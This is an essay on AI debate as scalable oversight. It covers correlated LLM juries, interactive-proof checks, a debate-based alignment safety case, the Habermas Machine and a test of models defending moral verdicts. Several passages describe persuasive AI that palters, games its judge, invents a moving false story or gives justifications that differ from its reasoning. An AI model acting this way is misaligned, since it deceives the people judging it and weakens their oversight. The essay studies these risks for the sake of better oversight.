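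Language-model jurors are also far from independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated the correlation between jurors' errors within juries made up of one model, where 0 means that jurors err independently and 1 that they always err together. On one benchmark, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models. By the standard formula for averaging correlated measurements, *n* jurors with correlation *ρ* are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so nine jurors with a correlation of 0.95 are worth 1.05 independent jurors.

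Juries that mixed models from different families also did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent. In a separate test, *SLMJury* (2026) formed every possible jury of three from five small models, and the best jury was right 89.61 per cent of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. The strongest judges shared most of their mistakes. Choosing jurors whose errors do not overlap might help more, but it requires knowing which questions each juror gets wrong, and nobody knows that when the jury is needed. When the models debated the verdict among themselves, every group did worse than its strongest member alone.

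People may differ from one another more than language models do, but majority voting added little when Carro and colleagues combined human verdicts. The voting rule can at least reflect how harmful each kind of mistake would be. *When consensus acquits* points out that ancient Jewish law, as the Mishnah records it, allowed a bare majority of judges to acquit but required a majority of two to convict. A city could likewise require a larger majority to reopen a bridge than to keep it closed. Such a rule makes one kind of mistake rarer, but it doesn't help if the jurors share the same false belief. A jury is worth more than a single judge only if most of its members are right about the claims a liar would choose, and those who are wrong are wrong for different reasons.

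### Counting checks instead of trusting conviction

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) remove persuasion from the decision as far as they can. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to establish a claim by answering challenges from a much weaker verifier. The prover is a language model, the verifier is a person, and there is no opposing debater. The person accepts the claim only when enough checks have passed, however convincing the model's explanations are.

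Their main example is a conference schedule that a model says has no conflicts. Before the discussion, the organiser writes a complete list of requirements, such as that no speaker is in two sessions at once. She draws one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the check fails, she rejects the schedule. If the list has *J* requirements and at least one is violated, a correct check passes with probability at most *q* = 1 − 1/*J*, however eloquent the model is, because it can't affect which requirement she draws.

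The organiser may also make mistakes. If she carries out a check correctly with a probability of at least *c*, the chance that a false claim passes is at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

Her evidence starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/*q̄*. She accepts the schedule when the evidence reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the largest risk of accepting a false claim that she will tolerate. Zhang and colleagues prove that the risk stays within *δ* even against a prover with unlimited computing power that adapts its answers as it goes.

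True claims are harder to protect. Suppose there are 20 requirements, the organiser performs each check correctly 95 per cent of the time, and she wants at most a 5 per cent risk of accepting a bad schedule. She needs 62 passes in a row. Even if the model always answers well, the chance that she makes no mistake in 62 checks may be as low as 4 per cent, and a single mistake can lead her to reject a good schedule. If she errs only once in a thousand checks, she needs 59 passes, and a good schedule gets through at least 94 per cent of the time. These figures come from the formula, not from measurements of real organisers.

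Stronger checks make the method much more practical. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, each check catches a false claim at least 80 per cent of the time, and the person doing the checking performs it correctly about 98 per cent of the time. If she can accept a 10 per cent risk of approving a false claim and a 20 per cent risk of rejecting a true one, she can use anywhere from 2 to 11 checks. A single check would miss too many false claims, and with 12 she would be too likely to reject a true claim by mistake.

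They also compare several small checks with one large one, using a claim about the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). Multiplying the matrices in full would expose any error, but under their assumptions a person does this correctly only 93.8 per cent of the time, which leaves a 6.2 per cent risk of accepting a false product. Five quick randomised tests take the same total effort and reduce the risk to 3.3 per cent, while still accepting a true product at least 91 per cent of the time. This advantage depends on how demanding the full multiplication is. If it takes half as much concentration as they assumed, the single check also meets the targets for both kinds of error.

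The proof requires the person's reliability to stay above *c* after anything the model might say. A persuasive model could still win by confusing her about how to perform a check, or by convincing her that an obvious conflict doesn't count. Comparing two times on a timetable probably leaves little room for this, but judging one step of an argument leaves more. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw a single step, and the judges' opinions varied so widely that the combined verdict was unreliable. Their own tests used a second language model in place of the person, so they don't show how reliable people would be. Answers that this verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

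The official could use this method for part of her problem by listing the bridge's load limits and comparing random entries with the inspection file. But no fixed list of records will show whether cracks of this shape stop growing. The theorem gives her no guarantee unless she has a check with a known chance of exposing a false answer.

### The conditions of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such an argument would need if developers relied on debate to train a model to be honest. The sketch concerns a model that does AI alignment research inside the company that built it, so it is a better test of what debate might achieve in practice than a general claim that truth wins debates.

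The argument rests on several conditions, some of which concern the judge only indirectly:

- The judge's verdicts have to reward honesty reliably enough for training to work. Elasky and colleagues describe this as a trusted reward signal and tested part of it in their experiments with programs and puzzles.
- Training has to converge, so that the debaters actually learn to play the game well.
- The debaters have to explore. If a model never tries certain strategies during training, the judge can never reward or punish them, and the model's record will look better than it should.
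- Obfuscated arguments must not win. Protocols such as prover-estimator debate address this in theory, for arguments that are stable.
- The setting has to tolerate a small number of mistakes, and developers have to keep training the model while they use it.

One possible response to the exploration problem is to hold one debater fixed while training the other to attack it, an idea that *Can we trust the judge?* attributes to Buhl and colleagues. The attacker then has a reason to search for flaws that neither the judge nor ordinary self-play would have brought up. This makes the judge's task easier only if she can recognise the flaws the attacker finds.

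An accompanying post, also called *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, explains why it matters so much whether a few errors are acceptable. If they are, and training continues, rewarding the right behaviour may be enough, especially if there is a tight limit on how often errors occur. For example, a research model that gives a false result in 1 per cent of a thousand tasks produces ten false results, and later work may well expose them. The post treats internal research as low-stakes in this sense, provided that security is adequate and the model is not extremely superhuman.

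Reopening a bridge is not low-stakes in this sense. Even if verdicts are right 99 times in 100, a wrong one could let a bridge fall, and the city can't correct that error by training the model further. If verdicts are only used to train a model, the judge can make scattered mistakes, but not mistakes that follow a pattern the model can learn. Even this more modest requirement is in doubt. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* acknowledges that the UK AI Security Institute itself identifies systematic human error as a weak point of the sketch.

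### May she refuse an argument she can't answer?

All of these remedies require something the judge may not have. Suppose the official hears an argument for reopening the bridge, can find nothing wrong with it, and still says no. Her refusal follows from the figures at the start, though it looks unreasonable. If she would have found the argument just as hard to answer had it been false, her failure to answer it is no evidence that it is true.

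The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended this kind of refusal in the essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the chronology of the ancient world, and found him obviously right. Then he read the critics and found them obviously right, and he kept changing his mind with each reply. He stopped only when he read other cranks, who were about as convincing as Velikovsky but contradicted both him and one another. Since they couldn't all be right, Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to keep his prior opinion and trust the archaeologists. He thought most people were sensible to ignore clever arguments for strange conclusions, because people who act on every argument they can't refute are easily led into dangerous beliefs.

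Alexander's experience resembles a sequential debate in which the judge sides with whoever spoke last. The official could also use his test by asking the same model to argue for "safe" one day and "unsafe" the next, without an opponent, and seeing whether she finds both cases unanswerable. If she does, she has learned something important about her own judgement, though nothing about the bridge.

The obvious objection to refusing every argument is that it gives up the premise that reasons should move us. Habermas's hearer may say no, but she does so because she finds the reason bad or wants a better one. A person who has decided in advance not to change her mind isn't taking part in the discussion, and her existing errors become permanent. She also depends on people who do let arguments and evidence move them, as the archaeologists whom Alexander trusts did in reaching their views. Alexander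 partly accepts this point. He is glad that some people still take strange arguments seriously, and thinks they are the ones who discover when everyone else is wrong. But if AI systems come to out-argue the experts too, laypeople may have nobody left they can safely defer to.

Refusing to be persuaded also favors one side in practice, because the bridge stays either open or closed in the meantime. If the official keeps it closed whenever she is confused, the debater arguing "unsafe" can win by keeping her confused, without showing that the pier is weak. A city that lets its judge abstain must therefore choose the default carefully and expect debaters to try to bring it about.

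Yet refusing to yield need not mean rejecting reasons. "You would have sounded equally convincing if you were wrong" is a reason, and a debater can answer it by pointing to a good record on similar questions or by offering something the official can check. She remains open to argument as long as she can say what would change her mind. This suggests a middle position in which she accepts the steps she can verify and gives the others only as much weight as the speaker's record supports. She should accept that the lorries are too heavy for the pier, however persuasive the speaker is, because her own subtraction would have given a different answer if the figures had been different. The claim that the cracks will stop growing should influence her only if the speaker has a good record on such claims.

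The judge can still be misled in the middle position. Her checks can't catch paltering, which misleads with true statements, so she still needs an opponent to supply the missing facts. Small errors also accumulate. If she checks 50 steps and is 99 per cent reliable on each, independently, the chance that she has made no mistake is only about 60 per cent, and a skilled speaker will look for the steps where she is less reliable.

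In a well-known schoolroom proof that 1 equals 2, every line looks correct, but one of them divides by zero. A pupil who can't find the error is still right to reject the conclusion, because she is surer that 1 is not 2 than that she has checked every line properly. She doesn't have to distrust arithmetic to do so. The official can reason in the same way if the debate concludes that a pier cut clean through will hold. But she has no such independent certainty about a pier with an ordinary crack, so she can reasonably let an argument she can neither check nor answer move her only very little.

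## What would the better argument be on a moral question?

Suppose the city learns, from a debate it has good reason to trust, that the cracked pier has a 1 per cent chance of failing this winter. It still has to decide whether to reopen the bridge. People on the far bank want it open because an ambulance now takes an hour longer to reach them, and people along the valley road want the diverted lorries off their street. Some drivers would rather not cross at that risk. Two copies of a model could argue about this as fluently as they argued about the cracks, but no later event would show which copy was right. Reopening may have been reckless even if the pier holds until spring, and reasonable even if it falls.

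Most of the debate experiments scored verdicts against known answers, but moral disputes have no answers that everyone accepts. Researchers could use a panel of ethicists or a national poll instead, but they would then be measuring agreement with the panel or the public. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, point out that debate's need for known answers makes it less useful on contested questions. Ratings of argument quality can't replace known answers, since in one experiment they favoured the arguments that the debaters did not believe. Testing whether the better moral argument wins a debate first requires an account of what makes a moral argument better.

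### Truth and rightness

Habermas's early account of the ideal speech situation treated truth and moral rightness in much the same way. His later book *Truth and Justification*, which has a chapter called "Rightness versus Truth", separates them. Everyone might agree, after the best possible discussion, that the pier is sound, and it might still fall the next morning. The pier's condition doesn't depend on what anybody accepts, so a belief about it could be shared by everyone and as well justified as possible, and still be false.

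Habermas doesn't think anything similar lies behind a moral norm. If everyone affected could accept a norm after a discussion that met the ideal conditions, there is no further fact it could fail to match, because its rightness consists in deserving that acceptance. *El estatuto de la verdad moral en la ética del discurso* (Gil Martín, 2022) describes this view as a moral constructivism, which Habermas defends against versions of ethical realism while still treating moral validity as analogous to truth.

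The analogy holds because people can be wrong about norms as well as facts. Krassimir Stojanov calls rightness a "truth-analogue" because a norm's validity goes beyond what people in any one place have justified. It does so through an unending process of taking in the perspectives and interests of everyone the norm may concern. A council that had heard only from people on the far bank could be wrong about the bridge even if every councillor agreed, and it would discover its mistake by listening to people on the valley road.

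### What a persuader could corrupt

Suppose a very persuasive AI system convinces every resident to accept reopening. If the question had been whether the pier is sound, the system would have corrupted only the measurement, like someone who bends the needle of a strain gauge without changing the strain. But if rightness consists in agreement, the system seems to have corrupted the standard too, because it would have made reopening right by getting everyone to accept it.

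Habermas can reply that an engineered agreement doesn't make a claim right, because rightness depends on what people would accept under the ideal conditions. This answers the crude worry that a good enough persuader could make anything right.

It helps much less when someone has to apply the standard. The official can't observe what the residents would accept under ideal conditions, only what they accept after actual discussions. She can look for signs that something went wrong in those discussions. Threats and bribes leave such signs, but a transcript of paltering is full of reasons, and the residents can't detect it by introspection. With the pier, the official also has evidence that talking to residents doesn't affect, such as the gauge. But evidence about what people would accept comes from people, and the system has talked to all the residents. She could consult people in another town,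 but only if the system hasn't talked to them too.

A second difficulty is that the standard itself, the universalisation principle (U), refers to each person's interests and values, which a persuader can change. Suppose the system convinces people on the valley road that the noise of lorries isn't worth minding. Habermas can say that people's understanding of their own needs is open to criticism in discourse, and that the ideal conditions exclude self-deception. This deals with a resident who still minds the noise but denies it, though it doesn't obviously deal with one who has really stopped minding. She is no longer deceiving herself, and in a later discussion, however free, she could accept an arrangement that she would once have refused. On Habermas's view, the persuader may then have changed what is right as well as what people believe about it. Upbringing and advertising also change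 what people want, but slowly and in many directions, whereas one system talking to everybody could do it quickly and in one direction.

A moral realist holds that whether the city ought to reopen the bridge is a fact independent of what anyone would agree to. On her view, persuasion can mislead people about that fact, as it can about the pier, but can't change it. She can still allow that what the city owes the valley road depends partly on how much the noise bothers people there, so the second difficulty partly remains. She has no answer key either, since her evidence about moral facts comes largely from people's considered judgements, which a persuader can shift as easily as their agreement.

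The two views differ more over who could settle the question. If there are independent moral facts, an AI system might in principle discover them on its own, and the city would need only a reason to trust it. Habermas has to reject this, because (U) requires real discussion among the people affected. If one official reaches a verdict after hearing two copies of a model debate, that requirement is not met, even if she never makes a mistake.

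### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind have built a system, the "Habermas Machine", that does ask the participants themselves. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a mediator that collects each person's views privately and then proposes a statement the whole group can endorse. It consists of two versions of the language model Chinchilla, which the researchers trained further for the purpose.

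About five people consider a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each writes a short opinion in private. One model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A program combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election, and the members then rank the leading drafts themselves. They write private criticisms of the winning draft, the machine produces revised statements that take account of the criticisms, and the group votes again.

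The machine therefore selects statements by how strongly it predicts people will endorse them. It doesn't check facts, so if the residents all wrongly believed the pier was new, its statement might repeat the error. The follow-up essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* acknowledges that the original design "deliberately bracketed" how well informed the discussion was and prioritized combining opinions fairly.

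The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, the researchers trained a member of each of 75 groups to write statements that competed with the machine's, and that member earned a bonus when the group preferred theirs. Participants chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human ones 105, but people still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators weren't professionals and didn't get a round of criticism and revision.

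Opinions also converged. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one person in every five groups joining the majority. In one set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge. But opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so mediation may matter more than AI.

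The machine took minority opinions into account. On average, the minority made up 29 per cent of a group, and the researchers estimated that its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one. The majority still grew more often. It grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, depending on the set of groups, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people. On five of nine questions, there was some evidence that people in different groups moved in the same direction. For instance, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Tessler and colleagues connect this with Habermas's proposal that people who debate freely will tend towards a common view. Another explanation is that the machine's statements leaned one way and influenced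 people's views. The researchers tested for this and found no significant relationship (*p* = 0.15), but the estimate was in the direction such an influence would produce, so the test doesn't rule out a modest one.

### Agreement as a target

The best-known criticism concerns the aim of reaching consensus. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but raises doubts about the nature of the agreement that such a machine produces. According to Zaghouani, in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition of the kind of discourse that ought to guide deliberation, not as a goal that deliberation should be structured to reach.

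Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with Habermas's view that people who argue over a disputed claim aim for an agreement based on reasons. But people who convince one another agree because each found the reasons good, whereas a system trained to raise endorsement can also succeed by making its wording vaguer. The residents might unanimously endorse "Safety must come first, and the city should restore access as soon as practicable" and still disagree as much as before about whether to open the bridge on Monday. This resembles judge hacking, with the participants as the judges. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* itself warns that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce "short, bland statements".

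Tessler and colleagues have a partial answer. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones, so vagueness does not explain why small groups preferred them. People may also endorse a statement because it records their disagreement fairly, even if they don't agree with all of it. A fair record would be useful to the city, but it would not settle the residents' moral argument.

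Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), objects to what the participants do as well as to the aim. Participants write opinions and rate statements in private, and never answer one another. Tessler and colleagues mention that privacy means nobody has to please the rest of the group, which in Habermas's terms removes one source of pressure. But participants also can't ask one another to justify a claim, and without that little is left of discourse. Palomo Hernández adds that a language model drafted the questions and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments, so the participants had no say in what to discuss.

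Habermas seems to have disliked the project, though the evidence is second-hand. The blog Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes the writer Alex Ross, who reports that Habermas had not given Google permission to use his name and "was horrified" when he heard about it.

Some critics would keep the technique and change how people use it. Zaghouani proposes choosing statements by how well they cover different views as well as by predicted endorsement, with a penalty for leaving out important criticisms. Participants could trace each clause to the contributions behind it and challenge up to three clauses per round, or more if their view was under-represented. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that such statements can help a public understand itself but should never bind it. Under either proposal, the city would treat a group statement as something for residents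 to argue about.

### Better by whose standards?

All of this assumes that people can recognise a better argument without already favouring one side. The political theorist Iris Marion Young doubted that they usually do. She argued that deliberation favours people who speak in a calm, orderly and general way, who tend to be educated and well off. Others may be included and still find that nobody takes them seriously. Young wanted storytelling and rhetoric to count as proper contributions.

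*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) illustrates how language can exclude people. The everyday phrase "how quickly cracks grow in glass" becomes "glass crack growth rate" in academic English, and experts often don't take an idea seriously until somebody puts it in such terms. A woman who describes lying awake counting lorries on the valley road may lose the argument to a consultant who speaks of "residual amenity impacts".

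A follower of Habermas can accept nearly all of this. Habermas's rules of discourse already let people express their needs, and (U) requires the residents to know how reopening or closure would affect each of them, which they learn in the woman's case from her story. Young's complaint is then that real forums violate the conditions of inclusion and equal voice, and she relies on those conditions to criticize them. This reply works as long as people can question a story like any other contribution, for example by asking whether others on the street sleep just as badly.

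Sharoff suggests that language models could turn people's stories into the structured arguments that institutions expect. That might get the woman a hearing, but the institution would still prefer structured arguments to stories. To win a debate, an AI can also invent a moving story about a sleepless resident who doesn't exist.

Letting in more styles of speech would not satisfy the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that power is part of what makes up social relations, so nobody can remove it from a discussion and leave only reasons. In her view, every consensus reflects some group's temporary dominance and excludes somebody, and calling it rational makes the exclusion harder to contest. She prefers a politics of open conflict between adversaries who accept one another's right to fight for their views.

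A Habermasian can reply that anyone who objects to an exclusion implies that the excluded people had a claim to be heard, which is the standard Mouffe seems to reject. Habermas also treats every actual agreement as provisional. Mouffe can answer that she is committed to liberty and equality politically and doesn't need a neutral argument for them. Neither reply is likely to persuade the other side, but her suspicion is useful even to people who reject her theory, because whoever runs an AI debate words the question, picks the judge and trains the debaters. For example, if city staff ask whether a 1 per cent risk is acceptable, they have already left out who would bear it.

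The philosopher Richard Rorty denied that an argument can be better apart from the audiences it would convince. People always justify a claim to somebody, and he thought the ideal audience they imagine is an improved version of their own. For claims of fact, Habermas can reply that people act on their beliefs, and that a bridge stands or falls whatever its users found convincing. He can't make this reply for norms, since he denies that there is any moral fact that could show an agreement to be mistaken. He relies instead on inclusion, which requires that an argument be able to convince the affected people who were absent as well as those in the room.

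Rorty could say that wanting ever wider audiences is itself a habit of liberal societies, one he was happy to share, and it isn't clear what would refute him. But he and Habermas would give much the same warning about AI debate. Training debaters against one judge makes their moral arguments better at convincing her, but it gives the people on the valley road no reason to find those arguments better.

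### What can be checked without an answer key

People can check whether a moral position is consistent even without an answer key. If a debater says that the city may expose drivers to a 1 per cent risk but must never do the same to ferry passengers, it needs to explain the difference. If it can't, it must give up at least one of its claims, though the contradiction doesn't show which. Consistency is a weak test, because someone who never cared about the valley road would pass it.

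A more demanding test is whether a position survives counter-argument, which is how Habermas thought people find out whether reasons are strong. In September 2026, Henselmans and colleagues applied this test to nine language models. They used 200 dilemmas in which neither option is clearly better and scored how well each model could defend its answer, regardless of what that answer was.

The test has four phases:

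1. The model gives a verdict. The researchers separate the reasoning that came before it from the justification that the model offers its reader, and test both.
2. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, matches each argument to one of the common patterns that the philosopher Douglas Walton and others have catalogued. Every pattern comes with critical questions. If a model argues for reopening the bridge to speed up ambulances, for instance, the judge may ask whether the city could station an ambulance on the far bank instead.
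3. The model answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score the answers by criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier, which ask whether the premises are acceptable, whether they are relevant, and whether together they give sufficient grounds for the conclusion. A criterion earns 0 if the answer doesn't meet it, 0.5 if it partly does and 1 if it fully does.

An argument from consequences and an argument from duty can both score well, because the questions depend on the kind of argument, not the verdict. The third column of the table gives the share of scored defences with the lowest score on at least one criterion. The last column shows how often the judge found the same pattern of argument in a model's reasoning and its justification.

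| Model | Average score | Defences that failed a criterion | Same pattern in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | Reasoning encrypted |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 79.5% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% | 66.5% |
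| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 58.0% |

The models rarely gave irrelevant answers. When they failed, it was mostly because their answers did not give sufficient grounds. Hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps" made up about 1.3 per cent of the words in poorly grounded defences and 0.9 per cent in the rest. Only 2.1 per cent of defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument.

The reasoning held up slightly better than the justification, by 0.02 to 0.04 points on nearly every criterion. This may be because a model defending its reasoning could see both texts, while a model defending its justification could see only the justification. The two also used different kinds of argument in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 16 per cent of the justifications but only 8 per cent of the reasoning, and Henselmans and colleagues suspect that models recast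 their verdicts in whatever terms are easiest to defend briefly. One judge model classified all the arguments, so some of the mismatch could come from inconsistent labelling. If the rest is real, people who read only a model's justification are often reading a different argument from the one it worked through beforehand.

The two judges agreed 89.6 per cent of the time on whether a defence had failed, and people settled the cases where they disagreed. Because failures were uncommon, much of this agreement could be expected by chance. Two judges who each failed 18 per cent of defences at random would agree about 70 per cent of the time.

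A larger problem is that Henselmans and colleagues did not ask the models to defend the opposite verdict. If a model can defend "reopen" and "keep closed" equally well, both verdicts pass the test, so passing doesn't show that a verdict is valid. The test can rule out a position that contradicts itself or rests on a false premise, but several incompatible positions may still pass.

The scoring also penalises some good behaviour. A model that narrows its claim after a fair objection may lose marks, although this would be a sensible step towards agreement in a discussion with the person who objected. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a justified concession from an evasive one. They conclude that where people disagree about values, the remaining criterion is whether the affected parties accept the justification, and they call for tests that include those parties.

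AI systems could prepare for this by working out what the affected people might object to. Henselmans and colleagues discuss one such proposal and note that Habermas wanted the actual people to take part. Both could help the city, since an AI debater may think of an objection that nobody on the valley road has thought of, and the people there can say whether it matters to them.

But a persuasive system can also obtain their acceptance, which is the problem that the Habermas Machine's critics raised. The city can measure how serious this problem is without knowing the right answer. It could randomly divide the residents into two groups and have the same system argue for reopening to one and for closure to the other. Suppose 70 per cent of the first group accept reopening and 65 per cent of the second accept closure. The groups differ only by chance and the two figures add up to 135 per cent,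 so at least 35 per cent of all residents would have accepted whichever conclusion the system argued for. The city should not then treat the 70 per cent as the residents' own view. It could let each group hear the other case, explain how the system chose its arguments, and ask again.
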